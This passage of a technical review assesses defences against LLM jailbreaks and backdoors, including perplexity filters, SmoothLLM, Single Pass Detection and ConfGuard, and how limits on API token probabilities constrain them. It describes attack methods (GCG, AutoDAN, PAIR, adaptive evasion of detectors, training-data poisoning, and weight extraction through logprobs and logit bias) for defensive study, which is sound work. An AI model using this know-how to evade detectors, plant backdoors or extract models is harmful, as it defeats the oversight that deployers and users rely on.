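| LLM-Guard | Llama-3-8B | 0 to 100% (21.7%) | 0 to 12.4% (2.3%) |
| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5-turbo | 0 to 24.1% (7.0%) | 0 to 18.7% (4.7%) |

The first column of results counts only prompts on which the attack had lowered confidence. The researchers chose the perplexity filter's threshold so that it would flag no harmless prompts, which means its false positive rate of zero does not predict the rate on new prompts. GPT-4 may have raised false alarms because the harmless prompts also contain instructions about confidence scores.

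The perplexity filter did much better against the strings of unconnected words, catching between 86 and 100 per cent of them on Llama-3-8B, depending on the combination. It has performed similarly against jailbreaks.

The other two defences change the system prompt instead of blocking it. For paraphrasing, GPT-3.5 reworded the system prompt. For SmoothLLM, the researchers made five copies of the prompt, replaced a tenth of the characters in each at random, and combined the five results. They ran both defences on both models. The next table shows the average fall in stated confidence, in percentage points, compared with the original prompts. A perfect defence would reduce the fall to zero.

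| Condition | Llama-3-8B | GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Attack, no defence | 3.9 | 7.7 |
| Attack, with paraphrasing | 8.6 | 12.6 |
| Attack, with SmoothLLM | 2.9 | 7.5 |
| No attack, with paraphrasing | −0.1 | 10.1 |
| No attack, with SmoothLLM | 0.9 | 4.1 |

On average, paraphrasing made the attack's effect worse on both models, and SmoothLLM barely reduced it. Even without an attack, paraphrasing lowered GPT-3.5's confidence by 10.1 points, more than the attack alone did. Llama-3-8B's average change was only −0.1 points, but individual changes were large in both directions, including a rise of 24.8 points. The wording of the system prompt clearly affects stated confidence, so a defence that rewrites the prompt is poorly suited to this problem.

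Only paraphrasing and SmoothLLM can be compared across the two models. GPT-4 caught a smaller share of attack prompts than the perplexity filter, but the two filters protected different models and were tested on different prompts, because the search for attack text ran separately on each model. The lower share therefore doesn't show that GPT-4 is the weaker filter.

Limited access explains only part of this split. LLM-Guard's scanner reads text and needs nothing from the protected model, so it could have checked the GPT-3.5 prompts too. GPT-4 could also have checked the prompts for Llama-3-8B.

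### Did the filter need GPT-3.5's logits?

Obadinma and Zhu did not test the perplexity filter on GPT-3.5 because it "is not feasible without access to logits". They also state that the filter requires access to the model's internal states.

This is true of self-perplexity. Scoring GPT-3.5's prompts with GPT-3.5 itself requires the model's prompt probabilities, which an ordinary customer cannot calculate from its answers. But "internal states" is too strong a term for what is needed, because a provider could return a logprob for each prompt token without revealing any weights or activations.

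But the filter does not need perplexities from the model it protects, and the formula in the study does not specify a scoring model. The researchers were already using Llama-3-8B to compute perplexities for half of their experiment. They also had the GPT-3.5 attack prompts as plain text, so they could have scored those with Llama-3-8B too. How well a filter works with another model's perplexities would still have to be tested.

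The researchers did use second models for other defences. GPT-3.5 paraphrased prompts for Llama-3-8B, and GPT-4 checked prompts for GPT-3.5. The assumption seems to come from how they classified the defences, which they divided into methods in which the protected model does the checking, methods that use an additional helper, and methods that alter the input. They placed the perplexity filter in the first group, which fits Jain and colleagues' use of self-perplexity. If they had treated the scoring model as a helper, they could have tested the filter on GPT-3.5.

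Testing the filter on GPT-3.5 would probably have made little difference to the paper's conclusion that current defences are inadequate. The filter caught only about a quarter of the fluent attack prompts on Llama-3-8B. It would probably have caught most of the strings of unconnected words on GPT-3.5, but those strings had little effect on that model's confidence.

### How recent papers classify the same defences

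Papers from 2026 often repeat the general point about access. Reš and colleagues write that many defences depend on a model's internals, so they can't be used on models available only through an API, and adapting them to each new model takes substantial resources. This fairly describes SafeDecoding and RTV. Reš and colleagues list the perplexity filter with paraphrasing, among defences that a deployer can place in front of an existing model, and do not apply this criticism to it.

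*LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026) describes the perplexity filter and GradSafe but tests neither. It tests three defences that it considers "suitable for black-box defense": a safety reminder added to the prompt and two families of classifiers, Llama Guard and GA Guard. But Llama Guard is a separate model that reads the prompt, and a perplexity filter or GradSafe can also use a separate model to do this. If a deployer can run one extra model, the protected model's hidden probabilities are no reason to exclude the perplexity filter or GradSafe.

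In research on backdoors, Wang, Zhang and colleagues list the access that several defences need. One of them, ONION, removes words from a prompt one at a time and checks how much the perplexity falls. Although ONION relies on perplexity, they classify it as a black-box method that needs only the protected model's text.

A defence can also be labelled black-box when it needs more access than the label implies. *DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) assumes a defender who sees the prompt but cannot access the protected model's activations or control how it picks tokens. Its survey of black-box defences still includes SafeDecoding, which has to control the choice of the first two tokens. The paper's own method does fit its definition. While the protected model prepares its answer, a second model breaks the prompt down into a structured outline, rebuilds the prompt from the outline and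 checks whether anything important is missing. In the main experiments, the second model is Qwen2.5-72B, whose weights are public, so a deployer who runs it could also use it to compute the perplexity of every prompt.

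## Which token probabilities do commercial APIs return, and why not the rest?

OpenAI's first API for language models returned the prompt probabilities that a perplexity filter needs, but the company began to withdraw them in 2023. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, returns no probabilities at all.

### Prompt probabilities from 2020 to 2023

OpenAI introduced its Completions API in June 2020 (OpenAI, *GPT-4 API general availability*, 2023). A customer sent a text prompt, and the model continued it. The "logprobs" setting returned the log probability of each generated token and of a few likely alternatives. The "echo" setting repeated the prompt before the continuation, so a customer who switched on both settings also received log probabilities for the prompt's tokens.

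Customers could set the continuation length to zero and get back only the prompt with its token probabilities. A user in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Possible bug?* calls this the "recommended trick" for finding the probability of a given string.

In January 2022, for example, a developer sent "Hello, my name is" to davinci, the largest GPT-3 model. The API returned logprobs of −1.70 for the comma, −3.10 for "my", −0.33 for "name" and −0.06 for "is". It gave no value for "Hello" because no token came before it. The average is about −1.30, so the perplexity is about 3.7. A deployer could have compared that perplexity with a threshold without running their own model.

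The researchers who built The Pile, a large open collection of training text, used the API this way to compute GPT-3's perplexity. OpenAI had not released GPT-3's weights, but for a few years any paying customer could obtain the model's self-perplexity.

The values varied slightly between identical requests. In the davinci example, the logprob of the next token, "John", was −4.1053 with echo and −4.1048 without it. A difference that small would affect a filter only if a prompt fell almost exactly on the threshold.

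### The move to chat models

OpenAI launched Chat Completions, a separate API for chat models, in March 2023. OpenAI reported that by July it accounted for 97 per cent of GPT usage through the API. Chat Completions returned text without logprobs. OpenAI promised to add them, but only "for completion tokens", which are the tokens the model generates.

The older API received one more notable model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The programmer Simon Willison called logprobs the most interesting feature of completion models when he released *LLM 0.11*, a tool for working with language models, in September 2023. Each returned token came with up to five alternatives. In October, OpenAI stopped customers from combining echo and logprobs on this model. Customers could still use either setting alone, but they needed both to get the probabilities of a prompt's tokens.

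Accounts differ on how far the change went. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a general removal. The documentation for CAPPr, a software library that uses OpenAI's completion models to score text, excludes only gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Developers reported at the time that OpenAI's base models, which it had not trained to follow instructions, still accepted the combination. If they were right, a deployer could still get a prompt's perplexity from davinci-002, a base model on the same API, but no longer from OpenAI's newest completion model.

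OpenAI added logprobs to Chat Completions around the end of 2023, and developers were using them with GPT-3.5-turbo by early January 2024. The API returned logprobs only for output tokens. One customer had asked whether prompt logprobs would come back too, in *Logprobs are missing from the Chat endpoints*, the forum thread where OpenAI announced the addition. The customer's company relied on prompt logprobs and was already considering a move to open models.

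GPT-3.5-turbo was accurately described as a black box in 2023, when its chat API returned only text. From early 2024 the API also returned probabilities for output tokens, though not for prompt tokens, which made access grey-box in the strict sense.

### What OpenAI returned in late 2026

OpenAI's chat API lets a customer request the logprob of each output token and of up to 20 alternatives at each position, according to its current reference, *Create chat completion*. The limit on alternatives was five when Carlini and colleagues studied the API. If the model picks a token outside its top 20, the API returns −9999 in place of the real logprob. Software that averages logprobs has to handle this value separately, because a single −9999 would dominate the average.

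The API response contains no logprobs for the prompt. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* shows customers how to calculate perplexity, but as a measure of the model's confidence in its own answer. An answer can have low perplexity even when the prompt is gibberish.

Reasoning models, which generate hidden working before they answer, are more restricted. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* instructs customers to remove the logprobs settings unless they set the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol never return logprobs because they lack that option, which GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer. OpenAI's *Changelog* for 3 September 2026 confirms this for GPT-6 Astra. The November entry for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol does not mention logprobs.

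| OpenAI model | Prompt probabilities | Output probabilities | Alternatives per output token | Shutdown date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci-002 and babbage-002 (base models) | Yes, by developers' accounts | Yes | Up to 5 | 28 September 2026 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not after October 2023 | Yes | Up to 5 | 28 September 2026 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | No | Yes, from around the end of 2023 | 5 at first, later 20 | 23 October 2026 |
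| GPT-4o | No | Yes | Up to 20 | 14 January 2027 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, reasoning off | No | Yes | Up to 20 | None announced |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, reasoning on | No | No | None | None announced |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | No | No | None | None announced |

A deployer could therefore see more token probabilities from GPT-3.5-turbo in 2024 than from GPT-6 Astra today. Defences that rely on output probabilities, such as the backdoor detector ConfGuard, can no longer be used with some of the models that deployers would most like to use. Deployers can still get these probabilities by choosing a model that can run with reasoning off, but they lose any improvement in answer quality that reasoning provides.

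Output logprobs have also been unreliable in practice. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a customer reported that GPT-5.2 returned logprobs with reasoning switched off, but that the same kind of request began to fail within a few days. Another user reported that GPT-5.4 models returned the logprob of the chosen token but an empty list of alternatives. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer found that the logprobs came back empty whenever the answer had to follow a fixed data format. These are individual reports, and OpenAI may have fixed the faults since. But a defence that depends on output logprobs needs a way to handle requests that return none.

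Developers can also lose access to logprobs when they upgrade to a newer model. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a developer describes having used logprobs to estimate how far to trust answers based on retrieved documents. After moving from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini, the developer had to remove the logprobs setting and look for another way to measure confidence.

### Other providers and open models

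Limits on token probabilities vary by provider. At the beginning of 2024, Google's API, like OpenAI's, returned the logprobs of the most likely output tokens, according to Carlini and colleagues, while Anthropic's returned only text.

The token probabilities a customer receives can also depend on which interface they use to reach a model. Google offers an interface that accepts requests written for OpenAI's API. When Jiri_Podivin, in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, requested logprobs from Gemini 2.0 Flash through this interface, the server rejected the setting as unknown. A reply on Google's forum confirmed that the interface did not yet support it. Customers using Google's native interface may still have received logprobs.

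Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can compute every token probability. Some software that serves these models still offers the combination of logprobs and echo that OpenAI withdrew, because researchers need it for standard tests, such as the many multiple-choice tests that compare the probabilities a model gives to several fixed answers. NVIDIA's *Evaluate LLMs Using Log-Probabilities* tells users to run such tests through a completions endpoint that supports both features, and warns that a chat endpoint won't work. A deployer who rents an open model from a hosting company would have to check that the host supports both.

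### The retirement of GPT-3.5-turbo

OpenAI announced in April 2026 that it would shut down GPT-3.5-turbo on 23 October, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. The 1106 version, which Chao and colleagues and Xu, Liu and colleagues used in their tests, was due to shut down earlier, on 28 September. By November, neither was on OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns. After shutdown, a model no longer accepts requests through the standard API, although OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity to keep using it.

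The retirement of GPT-3.5-turbo means that most deployers no longer have to decide how to protect it. It also makes published experiments harder to repeat. Researchers who kept their attack prompts can still score them with another model, but they can no longer check in the usual way which ones GPT-3.5-turbo would answer.

The last OpenAI models known to return prompt probabilities had the same 28 September shutdown date. In November, OpenAI's *Create completion*, the reference for the older API, still described echo and logprobs, but it named only the two base models and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. A customer who read only that page could easily conclude that prompt scoring was still available.

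OpenAI will also shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in January 2027. It recommends replacing both with GPT-6 Luna, which returns output probabilities only when reasoning is off.

### How logprobs revealed part of a model

The best-documented reason to withhold probabilities is an attack by Carlini and colleagues. They showed that a commercial API's answers could reveal the exact size of one of a model's layers and the weights in it.

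The attack relies on how a language model produces logits. The model summarises the text so far in a list of internal numbers, which its last layer converts into one logit for each token in the vocabulary. The list is much shorter than the vocabulary. Versions of the open model LLaMA, for example, use between 4,096 and 8,192 internal numbers and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

As a result, the logits cannot vary independently. For example, a tiny model with two internal numbers and a vocabulary of three tokens would produce three logits for each prompt, which can be plotted as a point in three-dimensional space. The points for all prompts would lie on the same plane, because two numbers determine all three logits. An outsider who notices the plane learns that the model has two internal numbers.

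The same reasoning works for a real model, with more dimensions. Carlini and colleagues collected logits from the open model Pythia-1.4B for random prompts. Each of the first 2,048 sets of logits added a new dimension, and every later set was a combination of earlier ones, so the model's internal list had to contain 2,048 numbers. They also recovered the weights of the last layer from the same data, apart from a mathematical transformation that cannot be determined from the outputs.

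The researchers knew of no commercial API that returned a full set of logits. OpenAI's API returned only the top few logprobs, but it also offered "logit bias", which lets a customer raise or lower the logits of chosen tokens, for example to ban a word or restrict an answer to a fixed list of options. The researchers could combine the two features to recover the values of tokens that the API normally hid.

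They tested the attack on five OpenAI models, with the company's permission.

| Model | Cost of finding the layer's size | Cost of recovering its weights |
|---|---|---|
| ada | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the two GPT-3.5 sizes. The researchers recovered the weights of only ada and babbage, and deleted the data afterwards.

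The stolen layer is a small part of a model and is not enough to run a copy of GPT-3.5. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences and no obvious way to extend the attack to deeper layers, but they were concerned that it was possible at all. The layer's size is also informative because it often correlates with the model's total size, which OpenAI and Google kept secret.

Both companies changed their APIs in response, to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues report that providers had already begun to restrict how customers could use logit bias. The feature was still in OpenAI's chat reference in November 2026.

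The researchers had suggested several remedies, all with drawbacks for ordinary customers. A provider could remove logit bias, replace it with a list of banned words, add random noise to the logits, or refuse requests that use logit bias and logprobs together. They compared the last option to OpenAI's earlier ban on combining echo with logprobs. Hiding logprobs would have made their attack ten times as expensive but would not have prevented it, because the attack also worked with logit bias alone.

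### Why prompt probabilities are more sensitive

Carlini and colleagues did not need prompt probabilities, but they point out that the old echo feature would have reduced the cost. With echo, one request could have returned probabilities for every position in a long prompt, while an ordinary request returns them only for the tokens the model generates.

Prompt probabilities also give the customer more control, because the customer writes the text and can learn the probability of any token in any context, however unlikely. The list of output probabilities stops at the model's top 20 tokens. A perplexity filter needs prompt probabilities because the tokens of an adversarial suffix would almost never appear in that top 20. They are also useful to anyone who wants to study a closed model in detail.

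OpenAI restricted echo in 2023, months before the attack became public, so the timing does not show that model theft was the reason. Carlini and colleagues, one of whom worked at OpenAI, mention the restriction as an example of a defence but do not say which threat it was meant to counter.

### Stated and suspected reasons

Providers have said little about why their APIs leave out some probabilities. The clearest stated reason comes from Carlini and colleagues, who report that OpenAI and Google changed their APIs because of the attack. OpenAI's 2023 technical report cites competition and the safety implications of large models as reasons for keeping GPT-4's architecture and size secret. That statement was about the model's design, but the same reasons are grounds for hiding probabilities that reveal its size. OpenAI lists the restriction on logprobs for reasoning models without explaining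 it.

Outsiders have suggested other motives, including hindering distillation, in which a developer trains a new model to imitate an existing one. In the example from *Speech and Language Processing*, a model continues "So long and thanks for" with "all". A copier who sees the probabilities as well as the text also learns that "the" was nearly as likely and "that" was not, which is more information for the same price. This commercial motive is plausible, but hiding probabilities can only slow distillation, because a copier can also learn from the text of the answers.

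Providers may also withhold some probabilities to keep system prompts confidential. Every output probability depends on all the text before it, including instructions that the deployer has hidden from the user, so the probabilities may reveal something about those instructions even when the answer does not repeat them. Deployers share this risk with providers if their applications pass logprobs on to users. A reasoning model's probabilities may also reveal something about its hidden working, which the provider may want to protect from competitors.

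Probabilities can also help someone write a jailbreak. An attacker learns from a refusal only that the attempt failed, but the probability that the model will begin by agreeing to the request can show whether the attempt came close. GCG works by raising this probability, using the model's gradients. An attacker without the model's weights can't compute those gradients, but the probabilities would still be a much better guide than refusals alone.

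Developers on OpenAI's forum had further theories about the loss of prompt logprobs. Some thought the company wanted to stop people from testing whether a model had memorised copyrighted text, since a model usually assigns high probabilities to passages that appeared many times in its training data. Others suspected that it wanted to stop people from using its models to detect AI-written homework, or to hide day-to-day changes in a model's quality. Prompt logprobs could technically help detect all three, but the developers offered no evidence that any of these concerns influenced OpenAI.

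Guesses of this kind have been wrong before. When OpenAI launched its Responses API in 2025 without logprobs, a user in *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* argued that the company disliked what logprobs revealed and would probably not add them. OpenAI later added them for models that run without reasoning.

A more ordinary explanation is that returning prompt probabilities would take extra computation or storage. To answer a prompt, a model needs only the logits at its last position, so a provider can skip the final layer for earlier positions unless it has to return their probabilities. Providers also store and reuse their processing of text that many requests share, such as a long system prompt, and they would have to either store the probabilities too or recompute them. The Completions API offered the feature for three years, so it is possible, but the extra work gives providers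 little reason to restore it for the few customers who want it.

### Who gains from the restriction

A provider cannot easily give token probabilities only to defenders, because deployers and attackers can buy the same API access. However, restricting these probabilities does not affect both groups equally.

Withholding token probabilities does little to hinder some attackers. The GCG suffixes that worked on GPT-3.5 came from searches on open models, and attacks that rewrite a prompt after each refusal need only the text of the reply. The restriction is a greater obstacle to people who want to measure a closed model precisely, whether to copy it, recover part of its weights or refine an attack against it. Carlini and colleagues doubt that this obstacle will last, because customers want the probabilities and attackers may find other ways to infer them.

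Deployers can't use self-perplexity or any other defence that needs the protected model's own probabilities. This matters less if another model's probabilities work as well, since the deployer would then mainly have to pay to run a second model.

Carlini and colleagues needed thousands of precise values for each of many prompts to recover the layer, whereas a whole-prompt perplexity filter needs only one number per prompt, and a rounded one would usually do. A provider that returned only this number would reveal far less than one that returned a logprob for every token. Attackers could use the score to check whether a prompt would pass the filter, but they can already estimate this roughly with an open model.

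## Can a defence run on the probabilities that an API does return?

A perplexity filter needs the probabilities of the prompt's tokens, but OpenAI's chat API returns probabilities only for output tokens. A deployer can try to reconstruct the missing probabilities by choosing the text that comes before each output token. Other defences use the output probabilities directly.

### Rebuilding prompt perplexity one token at a time

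A deployer can find the probability a model assigns to the fifth token of a prompt by sending the first four, requesting one token of output, and looking for the real fifth token among the alternatives that the API lists. Repeating this at every position gives a logprob for each token, and the deployer can then calculate perplexity with the usual formula.

This prefix method takes one call per token, so a 200-token prompt needs 200 calls. The prefixes range from 0 to 199 tokens and add up to 199 × 200 / 2 = 19,900 input tokens, about 100 times the length of the prompt. The number of input tokens grows with the square of the prompt's length, so a 2,000-token prompt takes 2,000 calls and about two million input tokens.

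The deployer already has the whole prompt, so software can send all the calls at once and the delay need not be long. A deployer could also save money by scoring only the last 20 tokens, where adversarial suffixes usually appear. That would take 20 calls and about 3,800 input tokens for the same prompt. However, an attacker who knew this could put ordinary text after the suffix.

A deployer can't score some positions this way. A single character can span several tokens, as OpenAI notes in its chat reference, and the API accepts only text, so the deployer can't send a prefix that ends in the middle of a character.

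### Tokens outside the list

The API lists only the 20 most likely tokens at each position. These include much of ordinary prose but hardly any of a GCG suffix, so most of the values are missing in the prompts that the filter should catch.

Logit bias once offered a way round this, but OpenAI obstructed it after the model-stealing attack by Carlini and colleagues.

Even so, a token missing from the list can't be more probable than the last token on it, or than what is left after subtracting the 20 listed probabilities from 1. The smaller of these two numbers is an upper bound on the missing token's probability. This bound is never more than 1/21, because 20 other tokens are at least as likely and all the probabilities add up to 1. Using these upper bounds in the perplexity formula gives a lower bound on the prompt's perplexity.

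The eight-token prompt from the earlier example had four ordinary tokens and four suffix tokens with a probability of 2^−14 each, which gave a perplexity of 256. If the API lists the ordinary tokens but not the suffix tokens, and the upper bound on each suffix token's probability is 2^−9, or about 1 in 500, then the lower bound on the whole prompt's perplexity is about 45. For a four-token window containing only the suffix, the lower bound is 512, while the true perplexity is 16,384.

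If the lower bound exceeds the threshold, the true perplexity does too, so the deployer can flag the prompt. In the example, the bound of 45 is high enough to flag the prompt at a threshold of 40 but not at 100, although the true perplexity exceeds both. Using the bound adds no false alarms, but it misses some attacks that the full filter would catch. It also can't clear a prompt when some token probabilities are missing, because those probabilities could be arbitrarily close to zero.

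A deployer could instead use the bound itself as the score, calculating it for a sample of harmless prompts and setting the threshold from the results. Suffixes should still stand out because so many of their tokens are missing. But this would be a different filter, so the deployer would need to measure its error rates separately.

A defence can also estimate the missing values. Probabilities usually decline fairly smoothly down a ranked list, so a curve fitted to the top 20 gives a rough idea of how the remaining probability is spread across the vocabulary. This helps measure a model's overall uncertainty. But a perplexity filter needs the probability of one particular token, and the API does not show whether a missing token ranks 21st or 50,000th.

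### What a chat model predicts

The prefix method depends on the model continuing the text it receives. OpenAI's older completion models did this, but they were due to shut down on 28 September 2026. A chat API puts the text in a user message and marks that message as finished, so the model begins a reply instead of continuing the text.

Suppose a user's message starts "This weekend I plan to go". To score "go", the deployer sends "This weekend I plan to". The chat model treats this as a complete message and will probably begin its reply with something like "That" or "It". The API then returns the probability that the assistant would open its reply with "go", but the filter needs the probability that "go" comes next in the user's message. The returned probability is likely to be low for ordinary prose as well as for gibberish, so it would separate the two poorly.

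A deployer can instruct the model to continue the text instead of answering it. The returned probabilities would then be closer to prompt probabilities, but they would depend on the instruction's wording and how well the model follows it. If the text contains a harmful request, the model may also start to refuse partway through.

### A constant for missing tokens

Ren, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Comparison for Dataset-Level Membership Inference in Large (Vision-)Language Models*, used a version of the prefix method on GPT-4o to detect whether a collection of texts was in a model's training data. They took passages of up to 150 tokens, used another model to paraphrase the second half of each, and measured how much the average negative logprob of that half rose. A large rise suggests that the model had partly memorised the original wording.

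This requires a logprob for every token in the second half, but Ren and colleagues assumed that GPT-4o returned the probability of only the token it picked. In their example, the text is "Today is a sunny and warm day", but the model continues "Today is a sunny" with "day", so the probability of "and" is missing. They use a low constant in its place, add "and" to the prefix and go on to "warm".

The test identified 94 per cent of the collections that GPT-4o had presumably seen, which came from books such as the Bible and *Pride and Prejudice*, and wrongly flagged none of the others. A simpler test, which compared the average negative logprob with a threshold as a perplexity filter does, failed on three of the four sources. Ren and colleagues suspect that the missing probabilities contributed to the failure, although a badly placed threshold caused similar failures on some open models.

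The full test was also easier than filtering. It compares two versions of the same 500 passages, so errors from the constant partly cancel out, while a filter has to judge a single prompt.

The constant can badly distort the score of a short text. The harmless four-token text in the earlier example had probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, and a perplexity of 4. If only the first token is the model's top choice and a constant of 2^−10 replaces the other three probabilities, the apparent perplexity rises to about 215. The 20 alternatives that OpenAI's API can return for GPT-4o would include all four tokens and make the result exact, at least for a model that continued the text.

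### Perplexities reported for GPT models

One recent paper appears to show that none of this is necessary. *SIPAKosa* (Gurursinghe and Jayatilleke, 2026) presents a collection of Buddhist texts in Sinhala and Pali and reports the perplexity of ten language models on it. On the Sinhala texts, the reported perplexity is 1.09 for GPT-3.5-Turbo, 1.62 for GPT-4o and 3.29 for Llama-3.1-8B, the lowest among the open models.

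They describe the GPT measurements in two incompatible ways. In the main text, they write that these models do not expose token probabilities directly, so they asked each model to assess the sentences and used its confidence in the response as an approximation. In an appendix, they call the results exact and say the API returned a logprob for every input token, in some cases in a field named "prompt_logprobs".

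OpenAI's chat reference lists no such field, and its logprobs setting covers only output tokens. The request in the appendix would therefore return logprobs only for the model's reply.

The figures are also easier to explain if they reflect how sure each model was of its own reply. If they measured how well the models predicted the texts, a perplexity of 1.09 would mean that GPT-3.5-Turbo typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 92 per cent, in a language with relatively little training data, and that it predicted the texts much better than GPT-4o did. A deployer who copied this procedure would get a plausible-looking number for every prompt, but a gibberish suffix would not necessarily raise it.

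### Single Pass Detection

The probabilities for the start of a model's answer can also reveal an attack. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (Candogan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that one or two candidates usually hold most of the probability for the first token when a prompt is harmless, while the probability is spread over more candidates after a successful jailbreak. This fits a result from the SafeDecoding work on Vicuna, where words that begin a refusal stayed among the most probable candidates during an attack.

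Single Pass Detection (SPD), a defence, records the negative logprobs of the 50 most likely candidates at each of the first five positions of the answer. It passes these 250 numbers to a support vector machine, a standard classifier, trained on labelled examples to separate harmless prompts from jailbreaks that worked on the protected model. If the classifier labels a new prompt as a jailbreak, the system withholds the answer. SPD adds little delay because the model would generate those five tokens anyway.

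Candogan and colleagues compared SPD with a perplexity filter that scored prompts using the protected model. The attacks were GCG and three methods that produce readable prompts: AutoDAN, which evolves a jailbreak script over many rounds; PAIR, which uses a second model to write and revise the prompt; and PAP, which rewords a request to make it persuasive. All the attack prompts had succeeded against the protected model. The harmless prompts came from AlpacaEval and QNLI, a set of factual questions.

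| Protected model | Prompts | Flagged by perplexity filter | Flagged by SPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | GCG | 98.6% | 99.8% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | AutoDAN | 0% | 100% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | Harmless, AlpacaEval | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | Harmless, QNLI | 3.6% | 0% |
| Vicuna (13B) | GCG | 75.3% | 99.0% |
| Vicuna (13B) | AutoDAN | 0% | 95.8% |
| Vicuna (13B) | PAIR | 100% | 79.3% |
| Vicuna (13B) | PAP | 0% | 84.0% |
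| Vicuna (13B) | Harmless, AlpacaEval | 0.3% | 12.5% |
| Vicuna (13B) | Harmless, QNLI | 2.7% | 11.7% |

The AutoDAN results show the main advantage of looking at the answer. AutoDAN prompts read like ordinary text, so the perplexity filter caught none of them, while SPD caught nearly all. The filter's perfect score on PAIR is surprising because PAIR prompts are also fluent. Candogan and colleagues do not explain this score. On Vicuna, SPD flagged far more harmless prompts than the filter did.

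### Single Pass Detection with partial probabilities

OpenAI's API returned only five alternatives per token when Candogan and colleagues tested SPD on GPT models. They compensated by reading the first 25 positions of the answer instead of the first five. The table gives the number of attack prompts in brackets.

| Protected model | GCG prompts flagged | Other attack prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged (AlpacaEval / QNLI) |
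|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 71% (100) | AutoDAN: 98% (150) | 13% / 7.6% |
| GPT-4 | 60% (15) | AutoDAN: 100% (25) | 10% / 9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 96.3% (400) | PAIR: 71% (100) | 16.5% / 10.8% |

SPD therefore works on a commercial model without full logits, though the GPT-4 figures come from very few attacks. The false positive rates are a bigger problem. On GPT-3.5-turbo, SPD caught 87 per cent of attacks and flagged 10 per cent of harmless prompts. In the earlier example of a service that receives a million prompts, 1,000 of them attacks, it would flag about 100,000 harmless prompts, and about one in 116 flagged prompts would be an attack.

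Having only five alternatives accounts for part of this. When Candogan and colleagues limited SPD to five alternatives on Vicuna, it caught 79 per cent of attacks instead of 94 per cent, and false positives rose from 12 to 14 per cent. The limit barely affected results on Llama 2. Further tests on Vicuna found that detection was considerably worse with fewer than 20 alternatives, and that using many more than 20 made little difference. SPD might therefore recover much of the loss under OpenAI's current limit of 20.

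SPD also depends heavily on its training examples. A version trained only on GCG attacks against Vicuna caught 98 per cent of new GCG prompts, 5 per cent of PAIR prompts and no AutoDAN prompts. One trained only on AutoDAN caught no GCG prompts. Training on PAIR worked well against PAP. Candogan and colleagues conclude that SPD can recognise an unfamiliar attack if it was trained on a similar type. Detecting a new type requires new examples, but retraining takes only seconds.

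SPD's training data also needs to include the kinds of harmless prompts it will encounter. On Vicuna, SPD flagged 68 per cent of coding tasks when its training data contained none. After Candogan and colleagues added 200 examples, the rate fell to 9 per cent. A company that used SPD in a programming assistant without those examples would have blocked most of its customers' requests.

Candogan and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack on Llama 2. They changed GCG's objective so that it also kept the output probabilities close to their average for harmless prompts. Ordinary GCG usually succeeded within 20 to 300 rounds, while the adaptive version never succeeded within 500. The result is encouraging, but the test covered only one search method and one model.

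Another experiment by Candogan and colleagues suggests a simpler way to evade SPD. When they told Vicuna to begin its answers to harmless prompts with "Sure, here is", the share that SPD flagged fell from 11.8 to 0.5 per cent, so SPD evidently does not mistake every agreeable opening for a jailbreak. An attacker might be able to exploit this by asking for a fixed opening long enough to fill the positions that SPD reads. The experiment used only harmless prompts, so it is unknown whether the instruction would hide a jailbreak.

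### ConfGuard

ConfGuard, the backdoor detector by Wang and colleagues, needs only the probability of the most likely token at each position. It looks for unusual certainty, whereas SPD mostly finds unusual uncertainty.

An attacker plants a backdoor by repeating a target sentence in the training data. In an example by Wang and colleagues, the attacker poisons 1,000 of 10,000 training samples, and the model trains on the data three times. It therefore trains on the target 3,000 times but on each clean sample only three times. It learns the target so thoroughly that, when a trigger appears, every token of the target is almost certain. Ordinary answers contain points where several words would fit, so a run of near-certain tokens usually ends before it passes ConfGuard's limit of ten.

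The main tests used three open models with seven or eight billion parameters, backdoored to output a command that downloads and runs a malicious script. On Llama-3.1-8B, ConfGuard caught on average 97 to 99 per cent of backdoored answers, depending on the dataset, and wrongly flagged 2 to 8 per cent of normal ones. A perplexity check based on GPT-2 caught 54 to 90 per cent and wrongly flagged 15 to 63 per cent. ConfGuard increased the average response time from 5.42 to 5.44 seconds, and it can stop an answer before the model finishes it.

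ConfGuard raised more false alarms when the model was confident for reasons unrelated to an attack. On one set of multiple-choice questions, it flagged 19 per cent of Qwen2.5-7B's normal answers, perhaps because the model's training data included similar questions. Famous quotations and standard software licences could cause the same problem, since a model may have memorised them. The tests also stopped each answer at 50 tokens, and longer answers are more likely to contain a long run of near-certain tokens.

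Wang and colleagues suggest that customers could use ConfGuard to check a model from a provider who may have planted a backdoor. But that provider also supplies the probabilities and could falsify them. ConfGuard is more useful to a deployer who trusts the provider but not the fine-tuning data. It is not designed to catch jailbreaks, which usually produce a new answer instead of a memorised sentence.

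### Models that still support these defences

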